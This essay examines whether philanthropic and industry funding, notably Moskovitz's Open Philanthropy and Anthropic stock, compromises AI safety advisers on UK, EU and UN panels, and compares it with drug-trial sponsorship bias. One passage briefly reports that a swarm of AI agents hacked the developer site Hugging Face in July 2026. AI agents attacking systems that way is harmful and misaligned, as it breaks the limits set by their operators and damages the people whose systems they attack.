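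The grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio personally, and a minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board plays no part in choosing grants. That is an important safeguard, but board members help guide the direction of the research, and someone who influences a programme's priorities can benefit from them without voting on an application. The fund published its first call for proposals on the day the government announced the board, so it's unclear whether Bengio influenced that call.

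The question in the Lords also covered which interests the board's members had declared and whether anyone had stood aside, but the minister addressed neither point. Kahl emphasised that this does not mean there were no declarations, and he criticised the institutions, not Bengio. Each office can check its own decision properly without anyone considering how an expert's several roles affect one another.

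### The European Union's scientific panel

Bengio also sits on the scientific panel that advises the EU on enforcing its AI Act. The panel can alert the EU's AI Office to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. Article 68 of the act requires each member to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". Members must also act impartially and complete a public declaration of interests. The European Commission must have procedures for managing and preventing conflicts of interest.

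On a plain reading, independence from AI providers does not include independence from philanthropies. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A foundation that only makes grants is therefore not a provider.

The case is less clear if the foundation's main donor owns shares in a provider, as Moskovitz did in Anthropic. The researcher would have no direct tie to the company, and the article does not mention a provider's shareholders. The duty to be impartial could cover such a grant, but the Commission would first need to know about it. Declarations that name research funders would help more than a stricter definition of "provider", because readers could then see and judge indirect ties.

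In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. It concluded that the only solution was for the Commission to avoid any conflicts of interest on the panel.

ICCL was writing about companies, but its reasoning applies to philanthropies too. If a Google grant can affect what a laboratory studies, so can a grant from Open Philanthropy. The difference is that Google sells the products the panel helps to regulate. But a ban on everyone whose institution had taken money from either could have excluded Bengio, because of Mila's funding, along with many other academics who know the most advanced models well.

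### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. The resolution calls for donations to the panel to be made public, but does not require the same for members' declarations. It allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, but sets no such limit on members who share a funder.

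The United Nations General Assembly appointed its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Ukraine abstained, and its representative saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

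Some ties between companies and members of the UN's AI panel are easy to find. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology firms, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. These companies have a more direct interest in the panel's conclusions than a philanthropy does, though four members out of 40 cannot decide those conclusions alone. Ties to funders are much harder to see because the UN page lists members' jobs but not their grants or shareholdings.

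In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel's preliminary report for omitting declarations of members' interests and the amounts and conditions of its funders' support. The report named the funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The critics said that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They disclosed their own ties in the same article: their laboratory's grants and Virginia Dignum's earlier seat on the UN body that had recommended creating the panel.

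They also objected that the report focused on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk, and covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. This focus reflected the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, though the critics did not doubt their integrity. In the climate panel's terms, this is a complaint about bias, which is remedied by balance.

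The membership looks reasonably balanced on paper. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist who campaigns against disinformation, and the other members include specialists in children's rights and AI ethics. This varied group may have found the case for catastrophic risk convincing, or a few prominent members may have had most of the influence. The report does not show which, because it presents a broad consensus and says only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues therefore asked the panel to publish its method for choosing priorities, summaries of its meetings and the views of members who disagreed.

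The United Nations said in its *FAQ* that having members serve in a personal capacity under the disclosure rules "helps to ensure that the Panel’s advice remains impartial and independent". It added that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) made the more specific accusation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An organisation that checks for conflicts should expect to find some, so the acknowledgement in the headline does not by itself show that the UN had failed to act. Kahl wrote in November that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. If so, the UN went further than its critics had assumed in July. But outsiders would need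 to see the declarations and the agreed remedies to judge whether the remedies were enough.

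## Does philanthropic funding make an expert an advocate?

A declaration of interests lets the public see an expert's tie to a funder, but people still disagree about how the tie affects the advice. Some critics say the funder profits from the advice. Others say the funder chooses experts who already agree with it, or that the experts are lobbyists for a belief in AI catastrophe. These accusations need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others.

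### The dispute over licences

The claim that funders profit rests largely on one policy, government licences for developing advanced AI. Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed them in 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed with Raji's warning that licences would entrench the leading companies. He argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give them an advantage. Levine, by contrast, expected licences to favour start-ups.

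The two sides were partly talking about different start-ups. Those that never train an advanced model avoid the licence, as Levine said, but those that want to compete with OpenAI have to get one, and they have less money than OpenAI to spend on lawyers and safety tests. Licences could therefore spare most small companies and still protect the leaders from their most serious challengers.

The companies were divided on licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition is hard to explain if licensing clearly benefited both OpenAI and Anthropic. Grantees who supported licensing were also contradicting a founder of the company in which Moskovitz had invested. OpenAI, Google and Meta later opposed California's SB 1047, which suggests that big developers don't always welcome rules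 aimed at them, although that bill did not require licences.

### Anthropic's shares and the future of safety funding

Moskovitz has promised to give away his profits, and Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reported that he and Tuna had already moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Coacci did not report whether this was all of their Anthropic stock. Because a donor can't easily take back shares that a nonprofit owns, the transfer answers the charge of personal greed better than a pledge does, but it doesn't better answer the charge of bias.

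Safety funding could soon depend far more heavily on Anthropic's success. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in its history.

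Berger told Smith that new giving could reach about $40 billion a year if OpenAI also went public and donors spent a tenth of their assets annually. Much of that would go to causes unrelated to AI. But one per cent of the $40 billion would equal the $400 million that the movement's funding bulletin estimated for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2025.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concluded that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Its example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood to analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. An organisation like Redwood can have a financial interest in AI share prices without owning shares if its next grant depends on those prices.

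Reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims could face the same problem. The company's rules for managing dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, recommend outside reviewers and require them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the 2026 version, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. These nonprofits have different rules on donations. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

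Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Some of the money may never arrive. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that leading figures in the movement had already drifted from their values. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so their donations can't explain what experts advised in 2023 or 2024. The charge of profit is therefore weaker for that early advice, which first made these experts controversial, than for the advice they may give once the new money arrives.

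### Choosing people who already agree

Funding can produce bias even when nobody profits and the expert is honest. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares big technology companies' support for research with the tobacco industry's. The tobacco industry funded research partly to find "receptive academics". Its research council paid for plenty of good science, but the people who controlled the funds, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. An honest scientist whose proposal was accepted could still contribute to a misleading body of work.

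Abdalla and Abdalla were writing about companies, whereas Open Philanthropy had no product to sell. But a funder that pays people to study AI catastrophe will mostly attract those who already take it seriously, so it doesn't need to tell them what to conclude. RAND says strict rules stop funders from influencing its analysis, and a CSET spokesperson said the centre has "complete and independent discretion" over its projects. Neither statement addresses how funding selects people, because both concern what happens after the funder has chosen whom to support.

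AI ethics researchers think this selection crowds out other problems. Raji said lawmakers might neglect the bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy risks of existing systems. Venkatasubramanian said Congress has so little attention for technology that it might legislate on AI once and move on. If so, a licensing law for advanced models could take the place of one on, say, biased hiring software. He also worried about the movement's spread through universities, because students' views "get locked in place for a long time".

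Hiday, RAND's spokesman, answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress. The critics had some access to policymakers. Raji attended the Senate's AI forum in September 2023, and the White House had published Venkatasubramanian's blueprint the year before. But a fellow who works in a congressional office every day has more access than a critic who spends a few hours with senators at a forum.

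Levine argued in defence that Open Philanthropy also funded many people in AI policy who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". CSET pointed to its own researchers who emphasise present harms. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published a long article about groupthink in AI safety. It included an accusation by Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient had denied her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". So the funder tolerates some disagreement, and a breakdown of its grants by the recipients' views would show how much.

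In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) conceded part of the critics' case, acknowledging that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other donors to "correct our blind spots". As Transformer noted, new donors will do this only if Anthropic's newly rich employees don't leave their giving decisions to Coefficient.

A more practical defence is that governments have few other sources of expertise. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that Redwood's work would not exist without philanthropy. The main alternative is industry, which has also paid for much of the research on AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla found that big technology companies had funded FAccT, a conference on technology's effects on society, every year. At NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics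 workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company. A government that rejected every expert whose funder had a stake in AI policy would also lose many of the critics.

People without EA grants also worry about AI. A week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. These figures come from a hostile account, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The companies the signatories wanted to slow down paid their salaries, so philanthropic salaries do not explain why they signed. However, a letter can't show how common their view is among experts, and some signatories may have had ties to effective altruism.

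### The "doomer" charge

Wang, writing in a Stanford student newspaper, presented the letter as part of a premeditated campaign by effective altruists. The evidence was mostly people's jobs, donations and forum accounts. For example, one leader of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that helped with the letter, had spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety. These ties show that some organisers belonged to the same circles, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance. The breach also gave people a good reason to write a letter that month.

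Senior officials made a similar accusation in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and others called for slower development. Trump said the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax". According to Scribner, Sacks argued that the rules EA-linked groups wanted could handicap the United States against its competitors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Nolan and Forlini reported that Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth's complaint applies more to Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology than to the advice of think-tank researchers.

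"Doomer" is also a poor description of some of these people. Berger's original case for funding AI safety was that a catastrophe was improbable but would be enormous. Someone who reasons that way can support strict rules while expecting AI to turn out well. Anyone who recommends slower development should have to answer Sacks's point about competitors and justify the risk of falling behind China, but knowing who paid the adviser does not settle whether that risk is worth taking.

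The charge is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the funders profit. Nolan and Forlini reported that the administration feared a slowdown could sink the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. If that fear is justified, following advice to slow down would cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money, including the nonprofit that holds the $500 million stake. Both charges could be true of a policy that hurts small rivals more than the leaders, as Raji thinks licences would. A slowdown might also help the leaders by holding challengers back, but investors who had paid for rapid growth would probably still lose money.

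Critics combine the charges anyway. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linked organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic, which sells it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complained that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

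Sacks had financial interests of his own while he was advising Trump. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. As a special government employee, he needed waivers to work on policies that could affect those investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

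In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped to shape, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it. Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer". Like Raji, who objected to licences, he argued that heavy rules favour big companies, but two of the biggest, OpenAI and Google, also wanted the order.

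Andreessen Horowitz also joined Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg in forming a political spending group, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). The study examines regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. It found 249 instances in 100 news articles of tactics that companies and governments used to weaken or steer regulation, though it doesn't measure how often capture occurs. Among the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest requires less of it. Officials used much the same national-interest argument against effective altruism in September 2026.

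Sacks had a larger and more direct financial conflict of interest than a typical researcher with an Open Philanthropy grant, who owned no AI shares. He declared his investments, but he kept many that the British government would probably have made him sell, judging by its terms for Hogarth. None of this makes him wrong about China or state laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who wants a pause in the pursuit of superintelligence, told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than his conflicts did. Critics of EA-funded researchers could reasonably follow Bannon's example and concentrate on the researchers' arguments.

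### What drug trials suggest about funding and bias

Medical researchers have spent decades testing whether funding affects conclusions. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The main results were as follows, where a risk ratio of 1 would mean that sponsorship made no difference:

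| Outcome in company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results on effectiveness favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 implies that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method and did better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment), so the bias may come from choices that those checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against.

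Mixed funding may reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. However, companies might choose to pay alone for the trials they expect to succeed.

These findings apply only partly to philanthropy. A drug company earns money when a trial favours its product, whereas a grant-making foundation has no product. But the foundation has a programme to justify, and its grantees have a reason to keep believing in it, because an expert who decided that AI posed no serious danger would struggle to win another AI safety grant. Advice may also be easier to influence than a trial. The conclusions of sponsored drug studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies, and advice about AI catastrophe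 relies even more on interpretation because nobody can test the risk in a controlled trial.

Measuring the effect of funding on AI advice would be difficult. Analysts can compare drug trials because most reports declare their funding and many trials are similar enough to combine. Policy advice varies much more, and advisers don't always name their funders. Comparing funded experts with unfunded ones would also mislead, because the funder may have picked people who already shared its concerns. The two groups would then disagree even if the funding hadn't changed anyone's views.

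A better study would compare what experts recommended before and after their first grant, and include applicants whom the funder narrowly rejected. A government can do a simpler check on a single adviser by reading what the person wrote before the grant. If the opinions came first, the grant probably didn't cause them, though it may explain why the government heard from that person and not from someone who disagreed.
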